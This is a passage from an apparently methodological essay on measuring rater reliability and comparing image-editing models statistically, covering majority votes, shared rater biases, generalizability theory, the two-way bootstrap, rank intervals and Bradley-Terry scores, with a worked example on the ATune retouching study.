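- **The intraclass correlation for averages.** This gave 0.950 for the original WordSim-353 ratings. It applies to numerical scores that researchers average.
- **The bootstrap.** Here the software redraws the ratings within each item, rather than the items themselves. This gave 0.953 for the original ratings.

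They also found that the Spearman-Brown formula, using only two ratings per word pair, closely predicted the reliability they had measured for panels of up to 13 raters.

The bootstrap is unsuitable for the small panels common in image studies. Redrawn panels contain the same few raters' opinions, so they resemble each other more than two real panels would. If the reliability of a single rater is 0.40, the bootstrap would put the reliability of a three-rater panel at about 0.82, when the true value is 0.67. With 13 raters, the error is tiny.

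Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the agreement between individual raters, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the panel, which describes the resulting data. Publishing only the panel figure can make the raters look more consistent than they were. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-Ended Image Quality Perception*, had six annotators rate 180 generated images, 30 for each of six criteria. The reliability of the six-person average ranged from 0.652 for "cinematic narrative" to 0.919 for "human vitality", meaning natural expressions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the corresponding figures for one annotator are about 0.24 and 0.65. The researchers had picked images that ranged from severe failures to clear successes, which raises both the individual and panel figures.

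### Majority votes

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averaged ratings, and Wong and Paritosh left open how to extend it to majority votes. For a choice between two models, the majority-vote calculation is simple enough to do directly.

If raters choose each model about half the time, expected disagreement is 0.5, and:

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − percent agreement) / 0.5 = 2 × percent agreement − 1

An alpha of 0.40 therefore means that two raters agree 70% of the time. Suppose one edit in each pair is better, and every rater has the same chance p of choosing it in every pair. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70, which gives p = 0.82.

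A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.91

The same calculation for five raters gives 0.95, so a panel of five picks the worse edit 5% of the time, compared with 18% for an individual rater. The data would still fail Krippendorff's thresholds.

### Two studies with the same alpha

The 91% and 95% figures depend on every pair being equally hard to judge, but real studies usually contain some obvious pairs and some that are nearly tied.

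In an invented "uniform" study, raters have an 82% chance of choosing the better edit on every pair, as above, and alpha is 0.40. In an invented "mixed" study, 40% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and on the other 60% each rater is equally likely to choose either edit. Two raters in the mixed study agree on all of the clear pairs and, on average, half of the rest, which is 40% + 30% = 70% of pairs, so alpha is also 0.40.

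The two studies differ greatly in how often a new panel would repeat the old panel's verdict:

| | Uniform study | Mixed study |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New panel of three repeats the verdict | 84% | 70% |
| New panel of five repeats the verdict | 91% | 70% |

Larger panels make the majority verdict more repeatable in the uniform study but not in the mixed one, where each vote is equally likely to go either way and so is the majority, however many raters vote.

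Extra raters are still useful in the mixed study if researchers keep the vote shares. A larger panel shows more clearly that the difficult pairs are close to 50:50, so the reliability of the vote shares rises to 0.67 with three raters, exactly as Spearman-Brown predicts. Taking the majority discards this information, because it produces a winner even when a pair is close to evenly split. Alpha between the majority verdicts of two panels of three would be 0.68 in the uniform study but only 0.40 in the mixed one. The Spearman-Brown formula is therefore safe for averages and vote shares but can be badly wrong for majorities.

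#### Counting the vote splits

Researchers can tell the two studies apart by counting how the votes divided. With five raters and 80 pairs of edits, the expected counts are:

| Votes | Uniform study | Mixed study |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 29 pairs | 35 pairs |
| 4 to 1 | 33 pairs | 15 pairs |
| 3 to 2 | 18 pairs | 30 pairs |

The mixed study has more unanimous pairs and more narrowly decided pairs than the uniform study, with few in between. In the uniform study, the most common result is a single dissenting vote, a pattern that occasional mistakes produce.

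Panels of three can't show this difference. With three raters, the percent agreement determines how many pairs are unanimous, so both studies would have 44 unanimous pairs and 36 that split two to one. Agrawal and colleagues had three people judge each pair in their side-by-side study, so their vote splits could not show which kind of study it was. Four votes per pair are enough in principle to show the difference, and five also avoid ties.

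*ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo retouching, collected at least five answers per pair. A single rater matched the majority of the others 67.3% of the time, which suggests an alpha of only about 0.2. Raters gave ATune's edits 50.5% of the votes against those of Claude Opus 5. This near tie could mean that the two systems' edits were hard to tell apart, or that each system was clearly better on half of the photographs. Counting how the votes split on each pair would help distinguish these explanations. Claude's edits did better on one collection of photographs and ATune's on another, so the near tie partly reflects different strengths.

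### Errors that raters share

Averaging and majority voting both rely on independent errors, meaning that one rater's misjudging an edit doesn't make the next rater more likely to misjudge it in the same direction. The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that any added raters resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a varied panel of AI judges and therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

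One misread guideline is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose it tells raters to judge "the clock", and most of them wrongly take this to include the wall behind it. On nine pairs in ten, the misreading makes no difference, and each rater picks the better edit 82% of the time. On the tenth, it leads each rater to pick the worse edit 82% of the time. Raters still agree on 70% of pairs, alpha is still about 0.40, and new panels repeat old verdicts as often as before. But a majority of three is now right 83% of the time instead of 91%, and adding raters can't raise this above 90%. On the affected pairs, larger panels do worse, with a majority of three wrong 91% of the time and a majority of five wrong 95% of the time.

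When the right answers are known, researchers can estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The clearest measurements come from AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen with independent errors. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models predicted stock movements, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters. People may share fewer errors than language models, but the same formula applies to them.

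#### Taste and position

In image studies, one likely shared error is a preference for saturated colours. If most raters find vivid pictures more attractive, a model that brightens every photograph may win on "quality" even when nobody asked it to change the colours.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a similar effect for faces. In the study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, two of which were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one, even when asked to judge fidelity, though the effect was weaker than when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

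The researchers then simulated a leaderboard. When they matched attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points. When they chose the more attractive real faces instead, the real photographs led by only about 12 points, although the gap in attractiveness was much smaller. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings. Still, the experiment shows how a shared preference could lead a panel to rank a model that makes prettier pictures above one that makes more realistic ones.

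People also share position biases. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers choosing the astronomical images most like a reference image favoured those closer to it on the page. The bias was strongest in the phase where the options were often very similar. For chatbot answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that people's preferences differed by 5.1% depending on the order of the answers. Showing each rater a new random order keeps the panel from sharing this bias. Randomising can't remove a shared taste for saturated colours, but researchers can ask a narrower question or compare the results on pairs with similar colours.

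#### A reliable panel that could not rank anything

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes an extreme case from text evaluation. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles. The crowd workers' alpha was about 0.5, and the reliability of their five-person average was about 0.83. The experts' average was similarly reliable for coherence, at 0.79. But the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

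The crowd workers' scores depended partly on the article. The system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34% for the experts. The crowd workers' averages were repeatable but useless for ranking the systems. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The experts had seen each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

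Researchers can easily run the same check in an image study by calculating how much of the variation in the panel's average scores lies between models. If it is no more than chance would produce, either the models are about equally good or the raters were responding to something else, such as the subject of the photograph. High panel reliability doesn't rule out either explanation.

### Why patterns do more harm than noise

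Two studies can have the same agreement coefficient even if raters disagree randomly in one and systematically in the other. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) argue in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that systematic disagreement is much more dangerous. They point out that Krippendorff's case for a threshold of 0.8 assumed random disagreement.

To test the argument, they simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories. They corrupted the labels either with random mistakes or by overusing the rarest label, producing versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

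When the labeling errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. The errors had largely not affected what it learned, even at low kappas, so the usual test against corrupted labels underestimated its accuracy. When the errors came from overusing one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score because the corrupted test labels had the same pattern. Its measured accuracy was misleadingly high when kappa was below about 0.55, even where the true relationship was very strong. Where the relationship was weak, this could happen at kappas above 0.8.

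Their simulation was about training classifiers, but the argument also applies to ranking image models. Suppose model A is better on 60% of pairs, and raters make random mistakes 18% of the time. Model A gets about 56% of the votes, so the mistakes shrink its lead but leave it ahead. Suppose instead that the models are equally good, but model A's vivid colours give it an 82% chance of winning each vote on one pair in five, regardless of which edit is better. Model A again gets about 56% of the votes. Alpha is about 0.39 in both cases. Adding images or raters would make the false lead look more certain.

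Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two raters' answers are related on only the items where they disagreed, such as when one often gives a 3 where the other gives a 5. A relationship suggests a pattern, but finding none doesn't prove that the disagreement is random. The test has to allow for the missing agreements, because removing them makes even random answers look related. It also needs more than two answer options, since every disagreement in a two-way vote consists of one vote for A and one for B. For votes, researchers can instead check whether particular raters consistently favour one model, or whether disagreements cluster in one type of edit. None of these checks can detect an error that every rater makes, because it causes no disagreement.

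### When disagreement is information to keep

Everything so far assumes that there is a right answer and that disagreement gets in the way of finding it. Some researchers reject that assumption for subjective questions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that differences reflecting people's values are worth preserving for their own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for "an end in itself"). When a single decision is needed, they recommend following the example of courts, which issue the majority's ruling but also record the dissent.

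Disagreement is more likely to be meaningful if it persists when researchers collect more answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found such disagreement in a task that might seem objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Meaningful disagreement also tends to come from the same people across items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into the effects of item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and how particular annotators align or diverge. In its case study, stable differences between annotators mattered more than ambiguous items.

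Majority voting can hide disagreement among raters while appearing to improve the data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing three people's individual labels with their majority label raised agreement between people and language models (measured by alpha) by 0.08 on average. According to the paper, the majority labels are not necessarily more accurate, because voting can override a reasonable minority interpretation.

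For generated images, the best evidence of meaningful disagreement concerns safety. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of them judged how harmful each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs was. The agreement coefficient was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters. But some of the disagreement was systematic. When asked about harm to themselves, women had a 0.55 probability of giving the higher score when compared with men, and Black raters had a 0.57 probability when compared with White raters. These differences are modest, so group membership explains only part of the disagreement.

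If the single-rater reliability is 0.24, the average of 25 ratings has a panel reliability of about 0.89. Another 25 people recruited in the same proportions would give much the same averages, but a different mix of people might not. The average should therefore be reported with a description of the raters.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a separate automatic scorer for each of three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, instead of averaging across communities. Keeping them separate makes sense because the question was what each community wanted, not what an average viewer would prefer. Each scorer was trained to predict how well an image portrayed people as the community wished. One designated leader rated the images for each organisation after consulting its members. Alpha can't be calculated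 for a single rater, so the researchers instead checked one leader's ratings for consistency over repeated judgements.

Researchers can discount careless answers without discarding disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to discount unreliable labels while preserving consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data with such differences, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods of combining answers.

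If a minority of raters in an editing study disagree with the rest about the position of a clock's hour hand, that is a reason to check the image again. A three-to-two split over which brickwork looks nicer is a result in its own right and should be reported along with the winner. A panel of five is too small to show whether the two dissenters belong to a group with different tastes, but if the same people judge many edits, their ratings can show whether they consistently prefer, say, muted colours. This is another reason to keep the individual ratings, along with any background information that might explain them.

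## Deciding whether one model beats another

Suppose three people compare edits by models A and B for each of 200 photographs, and each rater has a 90% chance of preferring A's edit on any pair. Model A clearly wins, with about 540 of the 600 votes, but alpha is about zero if the researchers record each vote as A or B.

Two raters agree on 82% of pairs, which is no more than they would by chance, as in the earlier example of people who say "yes" to 90% of images. The 60 votes for model B fall at random, so raters do not agree on which photographs model B wins.

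Now suppose the software put model A's edit on the left for a random half of the photographs, showed every rater the same arrangement, and recorded each vote as "left" or "right". Raters still agree on 82% of pairs, but each side gets about half the votes, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64. The raters' choices are the same as before, with 540 of the 600 votes favouring model A.

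Both values are correct. The 0.64 shows that raters tend to pick the same picture from a pair. The zero shows that they cannot tell which photographs suit model A and which suit model B. Neither value shows which model got more votes. Researchers should report how they recorded the votes before calculating alpha. If the order of the edits varied between raters, they can calculate the first kind of alpha by randomly numbering each photograph's two edits 1 and 2 and using the same numbers for every rater.

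The opposite case is also possible. If all three raters prefer model A on 100 photographs and model B on the other 100, alpha is 1 and the vote is tied at 300 each. The 600 votes are then worth only 200, because the second and third rater always repeat the first. With k raters per pair, the earlier formula for effective votes gives the approximate number of independent votes, using alpha (for votes recorded by model) instead of the correlation between errors:

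total votes / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

For a given number of votes and a given vote share, a higher alpha therefore makes the overall share *less* precise.

### Reliable rankings from unreliable ratings

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a similar puzzle in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. Nearly every experiment finds this effect on average, but the task is poor at showing which people are more affected.

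Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains why reliability and statistical power do not always rise together. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, whereas the power to detect an average effect depends on the sum of the true-score variance and the error variance. Larger errors therefore reduce both, but larger true differences between people raise reliability while making the average harder to estimate precisely.

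In a translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly two raters ranked the systems. For a single document, tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When they ranked the systems on all the documents that both raters had judged, tau rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese, so the raters for Chinese agreed less than those for German on single documents but more on the overall ranking.

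Noisy ratings still matter when comparing models. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability weakens the measured differences between groups, and criticises researchers who have concluded that it matters only for comparing individuals. In an image study, careless ratings lower alpha and make the difference between models harder to detect, but alpha alone doesn't show how much harder.

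### Splitting a rating into its causes

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the single error term in a reliability formula into one for each source of variation. Peh and colleagues describe the usual version, in which people take a test with several tasks and several examiners mark it. In an image study, the models correspond to the people taking the test, and the source photographs to the tasks.

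Each rating is then the overall average plus a series of effects. The last column of the table assumes that the same raters judge both models' edits of each photograph:

| Effect | Example | Influence on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A's edits are better on average | This is the difference of interest |
| Photograph | A cluttered street is hard for both models | Cancels out |
| Rater | One rater is strict with both models | Cancels out |
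| Photograph by rater | One rater dislikes the street scene, whichever model edited it | Cancels out |
| Photograph by model | Model A is good at clocks and bad at faces | Error, reduced by more photographs |
| Rater by model | One rater loves model A's vivid colours | Error, reduced by more raters |
| Residual | Slips and everything else | Error, reduced by more ratings |

The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap between two models' averages would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new photographs and raters. For two models, its square is:

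2 × (photograph-by-model variance / photographs + rater-by-model variance / raters + residual variance / ratings per model)

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. "Raters" means everyone in the rater pool, provided that they share the work equally.

Suppose a study uses a five-point scale and 300 photographs, with three raters for each. The photograph-by-model variance is 0.5, the residual variance is 0.6, and raters do not differ in which model they favour. The standard error of the gap between two models' mean scores is √(2 × (0.5/300 + 0.6/900)) = 0.068, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.13 points. If model A leads by 0.2 points, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33, so the lead is clear. If it leads by 0.1, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, and model B could still be as good or better.

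The same arithmetic shows how loosely alpha is tied to the precision of the comparison. This table gives alpha within one model, assuming equally strict raters:

| Photograph variance | Photograph-by-model variance | Residual variance | Alpha | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.106 |
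| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.077 |

Adding photographs that are hard for both models raises alpha from 0.45 to 0.60 but doesn't improve the comparison. Making the models more uneven raises alpha to 0.71 but makes the comparison much less precise. Doubling the raters' noise lowers alpha to 0.29 but raises the standard error by only about 13%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of photographs.

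We can also calculate a reliability coefficient for the models themselves. If several models' true averages have a variance of 0.04, the first row of the table gives a coefficient of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0023) = 0.94, although alpha for single edits is 0.45. But like alpha, this coefficient falls when the things it compares are alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reports a value of 0.60 for one trait of chatbots and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement among the judges. The standard error is more useful because it is in points on the rating scale.

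### The size of the rater pool

In the example so far, no rater leans towards either model. In practice, raters' tastes differ, for example in how much they like vivid colours. Suppose the rater-by-model variance is 0.04 and the same eight people do all the rating for both models. The standard error rises from 0.068 to 0.12, and a lead of 0.2 points is no longer clear.

The rater-by-model variance is only 0.04, but it adds the most to the standard error because the study divides it by just eight. The study divides the photograph-by-model variance of 0.5 by 300 and the residual variance of 0.6 by 900. Adding photographs would not reduce the rater-by-model term, so the standard error could not fall below 0.10 however many were used.

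Spreading the same 900 judgements over more people costs little apart from recruitment and training:

| Raters in the pool | Photographs per rater | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 112 | 0.121 | ±0.24 |
| 20 | 45 | 0.093 | ±0.18 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.079 | ±0.16 |
| 150 | 6 | 0.072 | ±0.14 |

Each photograph still has a panel of three raters in every row. Readers can therefore infer little about the precision of a ranking from "three raters per image" unless the paper also gives the size of the pool.

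This variance is hard to estimate from a few people. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) demonstrates the method on simulated data in which three language models grade short texts. The estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with eight human raters has a similar problem, since its largest source of error may also be the one it measures worst. Researchers should at least publish the gap between the models for each rater, because a preference for model A shared by all eight is much more convincing than an average that depends on two people who strongly favour it.

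Kishore's example also shows how a reliability check can miss a source of error. When one model graded the texts repeatedly with the same prompt, the median alpha was 0.93, but the reliability of a single grade was 0.74 once other prompts and other models counted as sources of error. An image study likewise leaves out part of the error if it checks how its ranking varies with the photographs but not with the raters.

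An analysis can leave out the raters as a source of uncertainty if its claim is only about those particular people. For example, three art directors choosing an image-editing model for their own company do not need to represent anyone else. Kishore calls such a group fixed and asks researchers to say whether their claim is only about the raters they used or about a broader group, as in "users prefer model A."

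### Who should judge what

The calculation also assumes that differences in raters' strictness cancel out, which happens only if the same people judge both models. Suppose four of the eight raters score only model A and the other four score only model B. If strictness has a variance of 0.2, the standard error rises to about 0.35, and the comparison is nearly worthless.

Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies from their ratings to measure the benefit of assigning translations to raters more carefully. They counted how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first study. Giving all the translations of one document to the same rater roughly doubled this rate for German, compared with assigning translations without restriction. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents,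 helped less. This balances raters' strictness across systems but doesn't cancel a rater's reaction to a particular document.

For images, the equivalent is to have every model edit the same photographs and have the same panel judge all the edits of a given photograph. The software can still show the edits on separate screens in random order. Side-by-side voting already includes this pairing.

### The two-way bootstrap

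Researchers rarely need to estimate each variance to get an interval. They can resample both photographs and raters, a method that Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed for data such as film ratings, where each film has many viewers and each viewer rates many films:

1. Draw photographs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original study.
2. Separately, draw raters at random with replacement in the same way.
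3. Keep every rating of a drawn photograph by a drawn rater. If the draw includes the photograph three times and the rater twice, count the rating six times.
4. Calculate the gap between the models, or model A's share of the votes.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

When photographs are resampled to compare models, all the models' edits of each photograph must stay together. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), a study of whether image and video models match human judgments of what looks natural, resampled participants and scenes 10,000 times and used the same draws for every model. This prevents an unusually easy set of scenes from helping one model but not another.

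The choice of what to resample matters a great deal. For the study with 300 photographs and eight raters, Owen's formulas and the variances above give roughly these results:

| What the software resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Single judgements, as if all 900 were independent | 0.05 |
| Photographs only | 0.07 |
| Photographs and raters | 0.14 |
| Correct value | 0.12 |

Resampling individual judgements would make a lead of 0.1 points look almost significant. Resampling only the photographs is common. In *TextCanvasBench* (2026), six graduate students rated 900 images from nine generators, and the intervals come from 20,000 resamples of the prompts. These intervals account for variation between prompts but not between raters, and drawing more resamples would not change that.

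The two-way bootstrap errs on the safe side by overestimating the variance. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for this kind of data. Owen describes the overestimate as mild when each photograph has many ratings and each rater judges many photographs. Panels of three do not meet the first condition, which is why the interval in the example is about a sixth too wide. Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the single-judgement variance from the two-way variance. In the example this gives the right answer, 0.12, but in small studies the result can be negative.

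The method also extends to other sources of variation. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) gives each level of each factor its own random weight and multiplies the weights. A study that generated several edits of every photograph with different random seeds could include the seed as another factor.

With only eight raters, any bootstrap interval is rough, because every resample contains the same few opinions.

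### Comparing several models

With five models there are ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "win" at the usual 5% level would be 40%. The tests share models and photographs, so the real figure is somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

Holm's method corrects for this. It puts the p-values in order and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, until a result is above 0.05. That result and all the later ones are not significant. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.)

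*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) reports its results in a usefully cautious way. It takes the raters' most common answer for each comparison, tests whether one model won significantly more often, and marks each pair of models >, < or = in a grid, where = means the study found no significant difference. But the test counts a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one and treats the raters as fixed, so the two-way bootstrap is a better basis for the signs.

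#### Ranks as ranges

A list numbered from 1 to 5 implies that every model is better than the one below it. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use the pairwise tests to give each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. They apply Holm's method to each model's comparisons.

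This table applies the rule to four invented models on a five-point scale, with the two standard errors from the earlier example:

| Model | Average | Rank if the raters are fixed | Rank allowing for the choice of eight raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 3.8 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| C | 3.6 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |

Ranges taken directly from the bootstrap are unreliable when models are tied. This method ranks the models in every resample and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks. If two equal models happen to differ by two standard errors, the resamples centre on that chance gap, and the same model comes first in almost all of them. In simulations with tied models, Neuhof and Benjamini found that ranges from the bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from the tests.

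A model's range of plausible ranks can be wide. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament of coding agents, the first-placed entrant could have ranked anywhere from first to fifth, any of the next five could have been first, and no two neighbours in the ranking were distinguishable. Those ranges came from resampling matches, so they may be too narrow. The leaderboard still showed that the bottom three entrants were worse than the top six.

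### Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

When raters vote on pairs, researchers often convert the votes into one score per model. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The constant 400 puts these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A 60% share of the votes corresponds to a lead of 70 points.

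Elo's original method instead updates both models' scores after each vote, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The final scores then depend on the order of the votes, which is meaningless in a finished study. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI-written answers to scientific questions, uses Bradley-Terry for this reason. Many papers call the scores "Elo" whichever method they use.

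Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, work through an invented example with five AI agents and 211 votes. The first agent scores 1140, with an interval from 1073 to 1206, and the second scores 1050, with an interval from 988 to 1111. They also give a minimum margin of error for the score difference between two models compared only with each other. It is 681/√n points, where n is the number of independent votes, or about 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000.

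If every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores usually rank the models in the same order as their win rates. The scores are most useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, since a model compared only with weak ones would otherwise look too good. But a single strength per model can't represent an editor that wins on portraits and loses on landscapes. A model that never loses has no finite score unless the software adds a small penalty, as Kovuru and Jannu do.

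The intervals around these scores usually treat every vote as independent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is unusual in acknowledging this. Its intervals come from resampling individual results, although results that share a prompt may be related, and its saved table no longer recorded which ones did. The intervals also leave out how the scores would vary with newly generated answers or different judges. An image study can account for related votes if it stores the photograph and rater numbers with every vote.

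Kovuru and Jannu calculate a second interval that treats each judge's votes as a cluster. They would not publish this interval if only three people had cast the 211 votes, because three judges are too few to estimate the errors of five scores. Clustering by judge is enough on their platform because each task appears only once. In an image study, each photograph also receives several votes, so researchers should resample both judges and photographs and refit the scores each time.

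#### Ties

Bradley-Terry programs often count a tie as half a win for each side, while some studies drop ties. Suppose 30 people out of 100 prefer model A, 20 prefer model B and 50 see no difference. Model A's share is 60% without the ties and 55% with half-wins. A paper should report all three counts, because neither percentage shows that half the people saw no difference. If raters can also say that both edits are bad, the paper should count those answers separately, because two bad edits are a very different result from two equally good ones.

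### A test with 157 raters

*ATune*, from November 2026, applies most of this procedure to real images. ATune is a small model that retouches photographs by specifying how 13 properties, such as brightness and sharpness, should change. A search then adjusts the sliders of an ordinary photo editor until the picture matches those targets. The study compared ATune with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which set the same editor's sliders, and with two older systems, NeurOP and AdaInt, which were trained on experts' edits.

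Raters from a commercial crowdsourcing platform saw two edits of the same photograph in random order and chose the better one or "About the same". 157 people gave 9,253 answers about 1,837 pairs. The platform admitted only experienced contributors but had no attention checks. The photographs came from three public collections: FiveK, a standard set for retouching research; PPR10K, a set of portraits; and SPAQ, a set of smartphone pictures. The study gave each collection equal weight and calculated its intervals with the two-way bootstrap.

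| Opponent | Votes for ATune, ties excluded | 95% interval | Ties | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3% | 50.3% to 58.3% | 10.6% | 0.031 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.5% | 46.8% to 54.2% | 11.4% | 0.791 |
| NeurOP or AdaInt | 46.3% | 41.5% to 51.2% | 6.0% | 0.137 |

Agreement on single pairs was low. An individual rater matched the majority of the others 67.3% of the time, which implies an alpha of only about 0.2. The study could still estimate each overall vote share to within four or five points because it had hundreds of photographs and a large pool of raters.

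The lead over GPT-6 Astra is significant at the 5% level when tested alone. The paper's main text reports that it remains significant after Holm's correction, with p = 0.031, but the supplement lists 0.031 as the value before correction. The interval's lower end is barely above 50%, which fits the supplement. The correction covered two comparisons, with GPT-6 Astra and with the older systems, so the corrected value should be 0.062, just short of significance.

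However, the two-way interval is probably too wide because most pairs had only about five votes. Applying Owen's correction roughly to the published figures narrows the margin of error from 4 points to about 3 and lowers the p-value to about 0.007, which remains significant after doubling. The lead is therefore probably real, but that conclusion should not depend on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls.

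Treating every vote as independent would have given a margin of only 1.8 points and a p-value of about two in a million, making modest evidence look overwhelming.

### Significance and size

A statistically significant lead can still be small. Including ties, about 49% of answers favoured ATune over GPT-6 Astra, 41% favoured GPT-6 Astra, and 11% saw no difference. A 54.3% share is a 30-point Elo lead. Someone choosing between the two would reasonably give more weight to speed, since ATune takes a median of 42 seconds per photograph and GPT-6 Astra takes about 15.

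With enough votes, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A 50.5% share would be significant with about 38,000 independent votes, but the extra votes would not make the difference matter more to users. Researchers should therefore decide before the study how large a lead would be worth acting on, and compare the whole confidence interval with that figure.

A claim that two models are equally good needs the same figure. Finding no significant difference from Claude Opus 5 doesn't establish equality by itself, because a tiny study would also find none. If leads of less than five points are unimportant, the interval of 46.8% to 54.2% supports calling the two equal, since all of it is between 45% and 55%. The interval leaves the question open if a three-point lead matters.

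The results also don't show that Claude Opus 5 edits photographs better than GPT-6 Astra, even though ATune beat GPT-6 Astra and tied with Claude Opus 5. The two vote shares differ by 3.8 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points if their errors are independent. Ranking Claude Opus 5 higher would require a direct comparison, or at least a test of the difference between the two shares.

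ATune tied with Claude Opus 5 overall, but it got 44.2% of the votes on FiveK and 56.1% on the PPR10K portraits, a difference of 11.9 points with an interval from 3.3 to 20.6. Because this photograph-by-model effect follows the type of photograph, adding more photographs in the same mixture would make the average more precise but no more useful to a portrait photographer. The portrait result is more relevant to that photographer. ATune's lead there of 6.1 points over an even split is larger than its lead over GPT-6 Astra but less certain, with an interval for its vote share from 49.3% to 62.8%.

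## Dividing a fixed budget between raters and images

A team that can pay for 900 ratings per model could have one rater judge each of 900 photographs, three judge each of 300, or ten judge each of 90. Take the variances from the earlier example, 0.5 for photograph by model and 0.6 for the residual, and assume that no rater leans towards either model. The difference between two models' averages then has these standard errors:

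| Photographs | Raters per photograph | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.049 | ±0.10 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.068 | ±0.13 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.112 | ±0.22 |

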